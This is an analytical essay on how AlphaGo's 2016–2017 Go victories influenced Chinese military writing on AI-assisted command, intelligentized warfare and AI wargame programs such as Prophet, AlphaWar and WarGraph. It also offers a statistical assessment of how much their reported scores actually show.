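# AlphaGo's influence on Chinese military thinking about AI command and wargaming

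## The Go matches and the military that watched them

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays Go, a two-player board game about 2,500 years old. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence (AI) company that Google bought in 2014, built it. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the game's history, by four games to one. In May 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player, by three games to none.

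The matches drew the attention of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. Some of its officers and scholars began to argue that if a program could outplay Lee, a program might one day plan and command in war. Elsa Kania, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, noted in *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017) that it was odd for the PLA to draw lessons from a game, since it had usually drawn them from other countries' wars. Kania also reported that the PLA had held high-level seminars on the first match. It is harder to establish how far any of this changed what the PLA thought and did.

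### How AlphaGo chose a move

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Both players see everything on the board, which makes Go a game of perfect information. In principle, a computer can find the best move in any such game by following every line of play to its end. The number of lines of play is roughly *b* to the power *d*, where *b* is the number of legal moves in a position and *d* is the length of a game. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, put *b* at about 35 and *d* at about 80 for chess. For Go the figures are about 250 and 150, which gives a number more than 350 digits long, too many lines of play for any machine to search.

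DeepMind described its way round the problem in a paper published in *Nature* on 28 January 2016, six weeks before the Lee match. The best earlier programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out large numbers of sampled games from a position and favours the moves that win most often. That took them to the level of a strong amateur. AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks to narrow the search.

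The policy network proposes moves by giving every legal move in a board position a probability. DeepMind first trained it to imitate people, using 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it could predict an expert's next move 57 per cent of the time. The best result from other groups was 44.4 per cent. The team then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The trained copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of their games.

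The value network takes in a board position and returns a single number that estimates who will win. DeepMind's first attempt at training it failed because successive positions in one game differ by a single stone but share the same result. The network memorised the results of the games it had seen and did poorly on new ones. The team then had the stronger policy network play itself and trained the value network on 30 million positions, each from a different game, which mostly fixed the problem.

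During a game, AlphaGo combined the two networks by growing a tree of possible continuations, one simulated line at a time. At each position *s* in a simulation, it followed the move *a* with the highest Q(*s*, *a*) + u(*s*, *a*). Q is the average result of the earlier simulations that passed through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore starts with the moves an expert would probably play, and spreads to others as the bonus on those first moves shrinks.

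AlphaGo evaluated each new position twice. The value network gave an estimate, v, and a fast, crude policy played the game to the end to give a result, z. The program averaged the two and used the average to update Q for every move leading to that position. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move it had visited most often. Silver and colleagues found that the network trained only on human games supplied better candidate moves for this search than the stronger self-trained one, presumably because people consider a wider spread of promising moves.

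The single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, the first time a program had defeated a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. But Fan ranked far below Lee, and many people expected Lee to win.

### Seoul, March 2016

The five games took place between 9 and 15 March. AlphaGo won the first three, which decided the match. In the second game, it startled professional players with move 37 (counting both players' moves). Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone playing that move at 1 in 10,000, and quotes Lee as saying he had thought the program was merely a calculator until he saw the move.

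Lee won the fourth game, on 13 March. AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game, according to Google's day-by-day record, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). Then Lee played a wedge in the centre of the board at move 78, and AlphaGo answered with a mistake. The program still estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent, and that estimate collapsed only around move 87. AlphaGo then played a run of very bad moves and eventually resigned.

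The most likely explanation is the search rule. Google DeepMind also puts the probability of move 78 at 1 in 10,000, and a move with such a low P earns almost no bonus, so the search hardly looks at what follows it. Aja Huang, one of the program's two lead authors, said that June that the networks had misjudged the move and that the team had since fixed the fault. AlphaGo made another early error in the last game, on 15 March, but won after 280 moves. The fourth game was a problem for anyone who hoped to use such a program in a military headquarters, because an unusual move by the opponent had caused a winning system to fail, and the system's own estimates did not reflect the problem for several moves.

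### Wuzhen, May 2017

Ke Jie was 19 when he played AlphaGo on 23, 25 and 27 May 2017 in Wuzhen, a town west of Shanghai. He lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, and resigned the other two. Okun (2017), in *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient*, reported from the event that DeepMind had trained this new version entirely on games that earlier versions had played against themselves. After the first game, Ke said that AlphaGo had played more like a human the year before and now played "like a god of Go" (Sixth Tone, 2017).

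Few people in China saw the Wuzhen match live. Three Chinese journalists told Quartz that the authorities had ordered their organisations, by word of mouth, not to broadcast the event. One said the order also forbade mentioning Google's name. A Shanghai streaming company had already sent staff to Wuzhen but called them back on 19 May, when it learned of the ban. A written instruction that leaked online barred live coverage "in any form and without exception", including text commentary, though nobody could identify who had issued it.

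Accounts conflict on how much ordinary news coverage the match received. Writing after the first game, Joe McDonald of the Associated Press found brief reports that did not mention Google, and no television coverage. Reuters, in a story that Fortune (2017) carried two days later, said the match was widely reported by local outlets and on social media, and Kania described extensive coverage in official media.

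The authorities gave no reason for the ban. Google had closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 in a dispute over censorship and hacking, and most observers suspected a connection. Kania raised another possibility, that the defeat of China's best player by a foreign program was embarrassing. The ban can hardly have kept Chinese officers from learning about AlphaGo. The result was public, DeepMind had published the method over a year earlier, and by Google's count 60 million people in China had watched the Lee match online.

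### Why Go mattered

Go has millions of followers in China, and Ke was a celebrity there. The game is also reputed to teach strategy. Its Chinese name, *weiqi* (围棋), means roughly "the surrounding game", and foreign writers have often used the game to explain how Chinese leaders think. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, argued in *On China* (2011) that chess teaches the decisive clash while Go teaches patient encirclement. The analogy is loose and does not show that Chinese officers plan campaigns as they would play Go, but it helps to explain why people could treat a result in Go as a result about strategy. Kania drew a more exact link in the Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting* (2019), writing that Chinese strategists saw a machine devise better tactics than a human in a game they could compare to a wargame.

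### The PLA's thinkers and schools

Xi Jinping, the party's leader, chairs the Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the PLA. After his purges of senior generals, the commission has only one other member, Zhang Shengmin, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Under the commission, the Joint Staff Department plans operations and helps direct the forces. A reform in late 2015 and 2016 created the department as part of a new joint command structure, meant to make the army, navy, air force and missile troops fight together. The PLA was already remaking its command system when Lee played AlphaGo in Seoul, which makes it harder to credit later changes to the match.

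Three institutions do much of the PLA's thinking and teaching:

- The Academy of Military Science is the PLA's main research body. It dates from 1958 and at first worked on military theory in a Marxist mould, as the Jamestown Foundation's *China’s “New” Academy of Military Science* recounts. In 2017 it absorbed six other institutes, in fields from systems engineering to chemical defence, and the CMC put an engineer in charge, according to CCAS, an Indian research centre.
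- The National Defense University prepares officers for joint operations and has led the PLA's work on wargames.
- The National University of Defense Technology trains the PLA's scientists and engineers and carries out technical research. The engineer who took over the academy in 2017 had been its president.

Researchers at these places publish a lot and disagree with each other. An article by one of them reflects its author's opinion, and perhaps an institution's interest, rather than an order from the CMC.

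Researchers at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), a civilian state institute outside the PLA, built one of the first Chinese AI programs to beat human teams at a wargame. CASIA is unrelated to CASI, the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute.

### From informatized to intelligentized warfare

Chinese military writers divide modern war into stages by its leading technology. Informatized warfare (信息化) is their term for war organised around information technology, networks and precision weapons. Intelligentized warfare (智能化) is the stage they expect next, in which AI will matter as much as information technology does now. It includes the use of AI in intelligence analysis, training and command decisions, as well as in robots and autonomous weapons.

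Xi endorsed the newer term in October 2017, when he told a party congress that the PLA should speed up "military intelligentization". In the same speech he set more modest goals for 2020, which NDU Press (2019) summarises as basically completing mechanization and making strides in applying information technology. The PLA was therefore pursuing the third stage before it had finished the first two. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, the main early study in English, found no formal PLA strategy for AI and thought that technical officers and commanders probably held different views. The Pentagon's annual report for 2025, as quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*, still describes intelligentized warfare as what China expects the next military revolution to bring.

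### A force without a recent war

The PLA last fought a war in 1979, against Vietnam. Since then it has patrolled against pirates and kept peace for the United Nations, which is poor preparation for fighting a strong enemy. People in China worry about "peace disease", the decay of an army that has gone too long without fighting. Kania's Jamestown Foundation article also identifies a rigid command structure and inexperienced officers as weaknesses.

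An army in this position has to practice in other ways, and wargames are one of the cheaper ones. A wargame (兵棋) is a rule-based simulation of combat, now usually run on a computer, in which opposing sides make decisions. In Chinese exercises the "blue force" plays the enemy, as a red team does in American ones. Kania expected a blue force with better AI to make exercises more useful, both for training officers and for judging how the PLA would fare against a powerful opponent. Wargames also produce data on how commanders make decisions, which the PLA otherwise lacks. AI entered this field long before AlphaGo. From the late 1980s the PLA applied expert systems, programs built from rules that specialists write down, to its operations research.

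For a programmer, a wargame is much closer to Go than a battle is, because it has fixed rules, ends in a score, and can be played by a computer over and over. But a wargame is usually a game of imperfect information, in which players cannot see all of the enemy's forces, whereas AlphaGo's search started from a fully visible board. A program that learned to handle hidden information would still have mastered only the simulation. Kania asked in 2019 whether the PLA might overestimate how well the lessons of such games apply to real war.

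There are three kinds of evidence about what AlphaGo changed: Chinese officers' writings about the matches and about command, the recorded results of AI programs that played Chinese wargames, and dates, plans and purchases. The third kind can be used to check the claim that AlphaGo was China's "Sputnik moment", a rival's feat that shocks a country into a large new national effort.

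## What Chinese officers wrote about AlphaGo and command

Kania published *Battlefield Singularity* in November 2017, six months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. The report draws on open Chinese-language sources: news stories, government plans, articles by civilian and military scholars, technical papers and patents. Kania also spoke with PLA academics, some from the National Defense University. Kania acknowledges that open sources leave out whatever the PLA keeps secret and seldom give enough technical detail to show how good a system is.

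The report repeats Kania's claim that, with AlphaGo, the PLA was learning from a game instead of a war. A page earlier, though, Kania also points to the PLA's careful study of American defence programmes. Chinese researchers took a close interest in Deep Green, a project that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran in the mid-2000s. Its designers wanted software that would predict how a battle might develop and offer the commander a choice of plans. The Chinese analyses of Deep Green that Kania cites date from July and December 2016, after AlphaGo's match in Seoul. The match may have renewed Chinese interest in Deep Green, but the American project predated the match by about a decade.

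Kania found no agreed set of ideas within the PLA about AI in war, and describes the report's analysis as "somewhat speculative". The claim about AlphaGo rests on a few Chinese texts, which vary considerably in authority.

### The texts and their authority

The table lists the main texts that Kania cites, starting with an official department and ending with individual authors.

| Author | Title | Place and date |
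|---|---|---|
| Joint Staff Department of the CMC | Speed up the building of a joint operations command system with our military's characteristics (加快构建具有我军特色的联合作战指挥体系) | *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, 15 August 2016 |
| Editors of *China Military Science* | Summary of views from a workshop on the human–machine Go match and intelligentized command decisions (围棋人机大战与军事指挥决策智能化研讨会观点综述) | *China Military Science*, 2 April 2016 |
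| Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya, National Defense University | Challenges facing military command as the intelligentized era approaches (接近智能化时代军事指挥面临的挑战) | *China Military Science*, July 2016 |
| Chen Hanghui, Nanjing Army Command College | AI: disruptively changing the "rules of the game" (人工智能：颠覆性改变“游戏规则”) | China Military Online, 18 March 2016 |
| Yuan Yi, Academy of Military Science | Will AI command future wars? (人工智能将指挥未来战争？) | China Military Online, 12 January 2017 |
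| Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao, posts not given | Can AI replace commanders? (人工智能能代替指挥员吗?) | *PLA Daily*, 8 June 2017 |
| Li Renbo and Huang Jin, posts not given | Cool thinking about the AI craze (“人工智能热”的冷思考) | China Military Online, 29 September 2017 |

Of these authors, only the Joint Staff Department has authority over how the PLA commands its forces. It wrote that AlphaGo's victory had demonstrated the "tremendous potential" of AI in operational command, planning and decision support, and it called for AI, big data and cloud computing in the joint command system. Its article is the best evidence for Kania's view that the match made an impression at the highest levels. But the department wrote the article to explain Xi's remarks during his inspection of the CMC's joint operations command centre, not to respond to the match. It used AlphaGo as a topical argument for one part of a command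 reform that was already under way. The department wanted software to support commanders, a much smaller step than replacing them.

*China Military Science* is a journal of the Academy of Military Science. Its workshop brought together leading thinkers from the academy, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology. The summary is dated 18 days after the last game in Seoul. Its title ties the match to command decisions, so PLA scholars, not foreign analysts, made that connection. Kania also cites the summary on the coming of intelligentized warfare and the danger of the PLA falling a "generational gap" behind the American forces. The summary records a discussion, however, and does not commit the three institutions to a common position.

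Guo and Si went further in the same journal that July. They considered it inevitable that AI would enter command decisions, and they described a "command brain" as a core capability for future war. Guo headed a department at the National Defense University that trained officers in information operations and command. PLA academics told Kania that some instructors had started teaching about the likely effects of AI.

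The remaining articles appeared in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, or on China Military Online, a PLA news site. Publication in either shows that editors found an opinion acceptable, but not that commanders shared it. Yuan, a researcher who often writes about new technology, saw AlphaGo as a turning point because a program had shown that it could analyse and plan at a level comparable to what war requires, and might surpass the human mind. Hu Xiaobo drew a more practical lesson from the match against Ke in *PLA Daily* on 15 June 2017. Hu thought the PLA could use AI to make its training harder and less predictable, since AlphaGo's moves had surprised its opponents.

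### From the board to the battlefield

Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao wrote their article less than two weeks after Ke's last defeat. In a passage that Kania quotes, they compare the board to the battlefield, the game to the art of war, and the player to a commander facing a mighty army. Written out in full, the argument from Go to command runs roughly as follows:

1. To win at Go, a player has to judge complex positions and plan far ahead against an opponent.
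2. A commander in war needs the same abilities.
3. AlphaGo plays Go better than the best human players.
4. Therefore a program can, or soon will, command better than a human.

The conclusion does not follow as it stands. People use general judgement and planning to play Go, but a program can beat them without either. AlphaGo won by searching and evaluating positions on one kind of board, and its victories alone do not show that the method works anywhere else. Even if the method works for some military problems, command also involves problems that have no counterpart in Go.

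It is easier to support the more modest conclusion that software may help with any parts of a headquarters' work that resemble a game. One candidate is comparing several plans against a simulated enemy. The Joint Staff Department asked for this kind of help, and Chen and Zhou mostly did too. They expected AI to model an operation, simulate its course and improve the plan. They also expected its rapid recommendations to commanders to make up for human physical and psychological weaknesses.

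### Doubts about data and the "art of command"

Chen and Zhou's article is also Kania's main source for Chinese doubts about AI command. Machine learning often needs huge amounts of data. AlphaGo's designers had enough, but the PLA has little data from real operations. Complete data on one's own forces is hard to assemble, and complete data on an enemy is even harder to get.

Chen and Zhou raised two further obstacles: war is full of uncertainty and unpredictable people, and the "art of command" takes a creativity that machines did not yet have. They therefore answered the question in their title with "not for now". Their comparison between Go and war is the most quoted, yet they did not believe that a program could take over a commander's job, so it would be a mistake to sort PLA writers into believers and sceptics.

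In September 2017, Li Renbo and Huang Jin cautioned more generally that AI was not all-powerful and that the PLA should keep a clear head, set priorities and apply AI where it met an actual military need. Two months earlier, Li and another co-author had proposed AI helpers for small, scattered units, with duties ranging from mission assistance to psychological counselling and ideological work. Kania shared some of Li and Huang's concern and saw a tendency toward "perhaps irrational enthusiasm" in the PLA.

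Some civilian scholars doubted that AI would bring a new kind of war. Jia and Wang (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The impact of AI technology on the form of war and its strategic significance"), described current AI as a tool that processes data according to explicit rules. They expected it to improve individual weapons and units, make uncrewed ones cheaper and speed up decisions. They thought the result would be informatized war fought with intelligent units, an improvement on the existing stage of war rather than a new stage.

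### The battlefield singularity

The phrase in Kania's title comes from an article Chen Hanghui published three days after the Seoul match ended. Chen predicted a battlefield "singularity" (奇点), when combat moves too fast for human minds to keep up. *奇点降临* (2016) ("The singularity arrives"), an article about the Lee match in a civilian science journal, complained that people in China had been wildly hyping the idea of a singularity for years. They generally meant the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence as a whole. A machine that is merely faster than a person at certain military decisions could bring about Chen's version.

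Chen's argument also differs from the argument from Go because it is about speed. Chen predicts that AI and closer integration of people with machines will speed up decisions on both sides, and that each side will try to decide faster than the other to keep the initiative. Eventually, Chen argues, a human who insists on approving every decision will lose the battle by causing delays. Go players take turns, so a program gains little by answering quickly, and AlphaGo beat Lee by choosing better moves. The match may have prompted the article, but it provided no evidence for Chen's prediction.

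Military writers describe the human role by its relation to a decision "loop". A human in the loop (人在回路中) approves each machine decision. A human on the loop (人在回路上) supervises and can step in, while a human out of the loop takes no part. Chen expected commanders to move from in the loop to on the loop, keeping ultimate authority while machines did most of the fighting.

Some Chinese engineers were using the same distinction before AlphaGo, including in a 2010 paper on drone control that Kania cites. In 2016, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology applied for a patent on a way for one operator to control several drones. Kania thought the PLA had largely borrowed such concepts from American writing and had not yet defined them clearly.

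Kania warned in June 2017 that a human in the loop could become a liability at machine speed. *Battlefield Singularity* adds that some in the PLA recognised that future war might require taking humans out of the loop, and that the PLA might be less averse to this than the American military. It notes in a footnote that there was probably no consensus on the point. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then director of the CMC's Science and Technology Commission and the most senior officer quoted on the subject, instead expected the highest form of future intelligence to be a hybrid of human and machine.

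Later Chinese writers still argued from speed, but they used past wars as evidence. PLA Daily (2021) traced the length of the "OODA loop", the American colonel John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. It put the cycle at about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones found and struck their targets almost simultaneously. The newspaper concluded that decisions based on a commander's experience alone now looked slow and dull-witted. The Nagorno-Karabakh example concerns drone strikes on individual targets, so it is much weaker evidence about planning a campaign, for which a commander may still have hours or days.

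### A centralised army and its machines

PLA commanders tend to keep decisions at high levels and are reluctant to let junior officers act on their own initiative. Better communications have worsened this tendency by allowing "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥), in which a senior officer bypasses the chain of command to personally direct a small unit or even a single weapon. Kania thought the habit might reflect distrust of subordinates, but noted that there are very few studies of Chinese command culture.

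Two opposite predictions follow from it. One is that leaders who distrust their subordinates will prefer machines. A program does not need ideological education, and the PLA already tends to treat war as a science. Lieutenant General Li Qiaoming, an army commander in the Northern Theater Command, wrote in March 2017 that big data would make command more scientific and help lift the "fog of war". Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, predicted that authoritarian regimes would "naturally gravitate" towards full automation because they see people as the weak part of the machine.

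The other prediction is that leaders who won't delegate to people won't delegate to software either. The PLA also belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, which worries about its authority. Kania mentions that the Chinese company Tencent took down two chatbots in 2017 after they called the party corrupt and incompetent. A commander might reasonably hesitate to give a less predictable system any control over weapons.

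Kania did not choose between the predictions, and both could come true at different levels of command. A general could use AI to see more of the battle and personally give more orders, while refusing to let any system make the important decisions. Junior officers would then lose discretion to both the general and the machines. Jia and Wang, by contrast, argued that AI favours decentralised, changeable networks at the campaign and tactical levels, because such networks are more flexible and harder to destroy. An army that used AI in this way would have to give up some of the central control that its commanders value.

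### After 2017

Xi's endorsement of "military intelligentization" in a speech in October 2017 gave officers a much stronger reason to write about AI than a Go match could. For *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), Pollpeter and Kerrigan, analysts at the American research organisation CNA, collected 52 Chinese articles on the subject published between the day of the speech and December 2020. *PLA Daily* published 69 per cent of them, and researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote more than a quarter.

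Thirty-four of the 52 articles discussed cooperation between humans and machines. Most writers wanted humans to stay in command, especially at the strategic level, with looser control over machines in tactical combat. They argued that people design and manage the machines, that war is still a conflict between people, and that software cannot match human creativity. Some cited the PLA's history of defeating stronger enemies with flexible tactics, which they thought no machine could imitate. A minority expected machines to eventually replace humans completely, because war would become too fast and complex for people. Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding of what intelligent warfare is.

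The survey also offers weak evidence against the prediction that AI will appeal to leaders who distrust their officers. None of the 52 articles proposed AI as a remedy for poor officers, although the PLA openly discusses the "five incapables", a list of basic command tasks that some officers cannot perform. The evidence is weak because an author might hesitate to tell military readers that software should make up for their failings.

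Observers in Taiwan saw a similar mixture of interest and uncertainty. Hsieh (2020), in *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示* ("The PLA's understanding of intelligentized war and its lessons"), judged that the PLA was still at an early stage of observing, exploring and experimenting. He cited a November 2017 article by Zhang Fengpo, published a month after Xi's speech, whose title called for military intelligence to emphasize the human role.

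By 2025 the discussion had turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) appeared in *PLA Daily* that January. The second author, Hu Xiaofeng, is apparently the National Defense University general who had written in the same newspaper about the contest between humans and machines nine days after the Seoul match. He, at least, was still writing about AI almost nine years after the excitement over AlphaGo.

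### Commentary, belief and policy

It is hard to tell from these articles what their authors believe. An officer who praised intelligentized warfare after October 2017 was repeating Xi's term, so the praise is weak evidence of conviction. Insisting on the human role was equally safe, because Marxist and Maoist teaching holds that people decide wars. Specific objections are better evidence. When Chen Yufei and Zhou pointed out that the PLA lacked data on its own forces, they were describing a practical problem rather than repeating a slogan. Pollpeter and Kerrigan add that the articles they studied come from newspapers and similar outlets, which cover technical questions only briefly, and may not reflect the systems the PLA is developing.

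Commentary is even further from official policy. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, sees the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* as a decisive turn in PLA doctrine because it treated intelligentized warfare as the dominant form of future conflict. The National Defense University publishes that book, which carries more weight than a newspaper article by one of the university's professors. But the book does not set the PLA's military strategic guideline, the official statement of the kind of war it must prepare to win. Chai and Hsieh (2024), in *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰* ("The development and challenges of China's military intelligentization"), still gave that guideline as winning informatized wars. They were writing in December 2024, more than eight years after the workshop on AlphaGo, and described a change to intelligentized wars as a possibility.

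## How AI programs performed in Chinese wargames

Four months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, a Chinese program called Prophet 1.0 (先知) played a wargame against people at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College. CASIA had built it as an AI commander, a program that plays one side of a wargame by itself. According to Kania's Jamestown Foundation article, Prophet won seven to one without human intervention. In December 2017, it beat top teams three to one in another round.

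In slides for the Jamestown Foundation, Kania identifies the game at the 2017 national wargame tournament, where CASIA first tried out Prophet, as *Iron Armored Assault Group*. It simulates attack and defence on land at the tactical level, far below the joint campaigns that were the focus of the PLA's command reform. Hsieh (2021), in *From Chess to Warfighting*, instead describes Prophet as the AI for *Mozi*, a Chinese game of joint operations that closely resembles a British commercial one. But according to Kania's list, the tournament did not adopt the civilian version of *Mozi* until 2019, so the 2017 scores almost certainly come from the land game.

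It is harder to tell how good the opponents were. Kania mentions only "human teams". *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming* (張, 2026), an article by a retired Taiwanese colonel, says Prophet defeated a team of veteran staff officers, but the tournament was mainly for university students, including those at military academies.

The Chinese Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, which develops rockets, held its own contest in April 2018. Its program Xiao Yi (小奕) reportedly beat players from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University six to two, and also played a CASIA program. The academy intended the platform for training decision models for aerospace systems. From September to December 2018, universities, institutes and companies entered programs in an open series called "Prophet • Battle Sage", where the programs played people and each other. Kania reports no scores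 for the CASIA match or the series.

The national tournament meanwhile grew large, with nearly 100,000 entries in its first six years, according to *关于组织 2023 年第七届全国兵棋推演大赛“北理杯”京津分赛区比赛通知*, the Beijing Institute of Technology's notice for a regional round (北京理工大学, 2023). The tournament's main purpose was defence education, but the notice also lists speeding up the use of AI in military command and control systems as an aim.

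### What the scores can support

If each point in the 7–1 result was one independent game and the two sides were evenly matched, the eight games could have turned out in 2⁸ = 256 equally likely ways. The program wins exactly seven games in eight of those and all eight games in one, so its chance of winning at least seven is 9/256, or about 3.5 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for each contest, with the range of true win rates that fits the score at the 95 per cent confidence level.

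| Contest | Score | Chance of at least this many wins in an even match | 95% interval for the true win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet, September 2017 | 7–1 | 3.5% | 47% to 99.7% |
| Prophet, December 2017 | 3–1 | 31% | 19% to 99% |
| Xiao Yi, April 2018 | 6–2 | 14% | 35% to 97% |

None of the three scores is enough by itself to rule out an even match. Prophet's two results add up to 10–2, which an even match would produce about 2 per cent of the time, and give an interval of 52 to 98 per cent for its win rate. Combining them assumes that neither the program nor the standard of its opponents changed between September and December. If several games were against the same team, or against teams that played alike, the games were not independent and the uncertainty is larger.

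By this arithmetic, AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol was weaker evidence than Prophet's 7–1, since a player evenly matched with its opponent would win 4–1 or better about 19 per cent of the time. People still had good reason to find AlphaGo's win more convincing. Lee had a long professional record, AlphaGo had already beaten another professional 5–0, and a later version won 60 online games in a row against leading players. Prophet's opponents had no comparable record to measure the program against.

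### Rules or learning

If Prophet only followed rules written by people, its wins would have little to do with AlphaGo's method. A program can play well without learning anything if a programmer interviews good players, writes down what they do in each situation and arranges the rules as a "behaviour tree", which the program works through at every step.

The great majority of Chinese wargame programs followed rules drawn from human experience, according to *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a survey from CASIA. This was partly because such programs were easier to adapt to new scenarios and didn't need large amounts of training data. Since 2017, dozens of teams a year, and sometimes more than a hundred, had entered programs to play each other, and the best programs went on to play people.

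The survey does not name Prophet. Kania regarded Prophet as a proof of concept that could generate data for later machine learning, which suggests that learning had played a limited part so far and that the program was probably built mostly on rules, perhaps with some learned components. CASIA did have people who worked on game-playing AI. In 2017 it first entered an annual contest for programs that play *StarCraft*, a video game of real-time combat, with a team that included Yin. Its program came fourth and won 71 per cent of its games, according to the organisers' results (AIIDE 2017).

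### Why a wargame is not Go

In a wargame, terrain and limited sight hide some of the enemy's units, so a program has no complete position to search from or to feed into a value network. If it guesses where the hidden units are and searches as if the guess were correct, the search gives scouting no value, because it treats the enemy's positions as known. The best move also depends on what the enemy would do in every other position that looks the same to the player.

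Dice affect the result of every attack in the games that Yin and colleagues describe, which adds branches to the game tree. The same shot may destroy a squad, pin it down or do nothing. Lost units never return, and among expert players losing them often means losing the game, so a good move can lead to defeat through one bad roll. This makes estimates of a position's value noisy, and a program needs many more games to distinguish good decisions from lucky ones.

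The two sides are also unequal in some of the wargame scenarios, where red has the weaker force but better reconnaissance, and blue has more tanks. In Go, both sides have the same stones and nearly the same task, so a single network can learn by playing itself. In these wargames, a program has to learn two different jobs, and it may win too rarely as the weaker side in training to learn what works. Prophet's 7–1 contest score would also be less impressive if it always had the stronger side, and Kania does not report whether the players swapped sides.

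Go players take turns, and AlphaGo's search tree alternates between their moves. Hsieh points out that both sides in a computer wargame can act at once, so each must choose without seeing the other's choice. As in rock-paper-scissors, an enemy can exploit a predictable player, so the best strategy may require some randomness. A player must also direct many units together. In a simplified exercise that Yin and colleagues propose, each unit can move in six directions or stop. Five units therefore have 7⁵ = 16,807 combinations of moves, not counting firing, compared with about 250 legal moves in a typical Go position. The units' actions also take different lengths of time, which makes it hard to tell which unit was responsible for a success.

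Finally, there are few expert wargames for a program to copy, whereas AlphaGo began with a large collection of human games. Later versions of AlphaGo learned without human games, so the shortage need not prevent progress, but self-play takes a lot of computing power. Yin and colleagues say that AlphaZero, a successor that also plays chess, used more than 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. A wargame can also require thousands of decisions, far more than a game of Go.

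Programs can overcome some of these difficulties. DeepMind's AlphaStar dealt with hidden information and simultaneous action in *StarCraft II*, and by 2019 it ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players on the European server, as Hsieh recounts. But the game's designers keep its sides roughly balanced, and AlphaStar had years of recorded matches to learn from. Yin and colleagues, who finished their survey in 2021, knew of no work that had solved the problems of chance and unequal sides in wargames. Two of the learning programs they describe had succeeded only in simplified, symmetric fights between a few armoured vehicles.

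### AlphaWar and the AI "blue force"

CASIA's later program, AlphaWar, did learn, combining supervised learning, in which a program copies examples, with self-play, much as AlphaGo had. Yin and colleagues write that AlphaWar passed a Turing test against expert players in 2020, meaning that people could not tell it was a machine. The result became widely known only in 2023, when Chen reported in the South China Morning Post article *Chinese AI plays war games like a human* that even strategists who had played many rounds with or against AlphaWar had failed to identify it. The program still trailed the best human players in coordinating units and using weapons.

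The survey mentions the Turing test in one sentence and doesn't report the number of judges or games. More importantly, the test measures how closely a program's play resembles a human's, not how strong it is. A program that has learned from human examples should look human, so even a mediocre one could pass. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee, by contrast, impressed professionals because it didn't look like a human move.

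An AI program that resembles a human commander could be useful for controlling the "blue force", which plays the enemy in wargames. Major General Hu Xiaofeng had led the National Defense University's work on computer wargames since 2007, and the university launched its first system around 2014, two years before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. Hu has since looked for ways to bring AI into wargames. In 2017 he and two colleagues published an article on AlphaGo's breakthrough and the challenges of wargaming. In Yin and colleagues' summary, the main difficulty is simulating intelligent human behaviour, especially how a commander understands the situation and decides what to do next. Hu and his colleagues saw new opportunities in techniques like AlphaGo's.

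To teach officers how an American commander might fight, an AI blue force should make the choices that such a commander would make, including cautious and mistaken ones. A program trained only to maximise its score may find tactics that no real enemy would use. These could still surprise officers and test their plans, but would be poor practice for fighting a particular opponent. Neither a 7–1 score nor a pass in a Turing test shows that a program can imitate a specific foreign army.

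### Miaosuan and the 108 matches

CASIA also runs a platform for such contests, Miaosuan (庙算), named after the calculations that Sun Tzu advised rulers to make before a war. Programs can play each other there, play people or join mixed teams. The PLA's Information Engineering University built a program from behaviour trees, and the officers' college of the People's Armed Police built one that improves a library of human strategies with algorithms modelled on ant colonies or wolf packs. Yin and colleagues judged that some programs had reached expert level in particular scenarios.

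Researchers also use the platform's records to train models. In *An Interpretable Wargame Situation Prediction Method Based on Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Shang and colleagues (2025) used 108 of its land battles from 2021 to train WarGraph, a model that predicts who will win. A CASIA laboratory funded the work. WarGraph represents units and terrain as a network of relations, such as which unit can see or hit which, and tracks how the network changes during the battle. It does for a wargame roughly what AlphaGo's value network did for Go, and it also identifies the moments that most affected its prediction.

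Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of up to 90.91 per cent for WarGraph, about 9.09 points better than rival models. Nearly every accuracy in the comparison is a multiple of 1/22 (86.36 per cent is 19/22, for example, and 77.27 per cent is 17/22), so the test set was probably 22 matches, about a fifth of the 108. If so, WarGraph predicted 20 matches correctly and the best rivals predicted 18.

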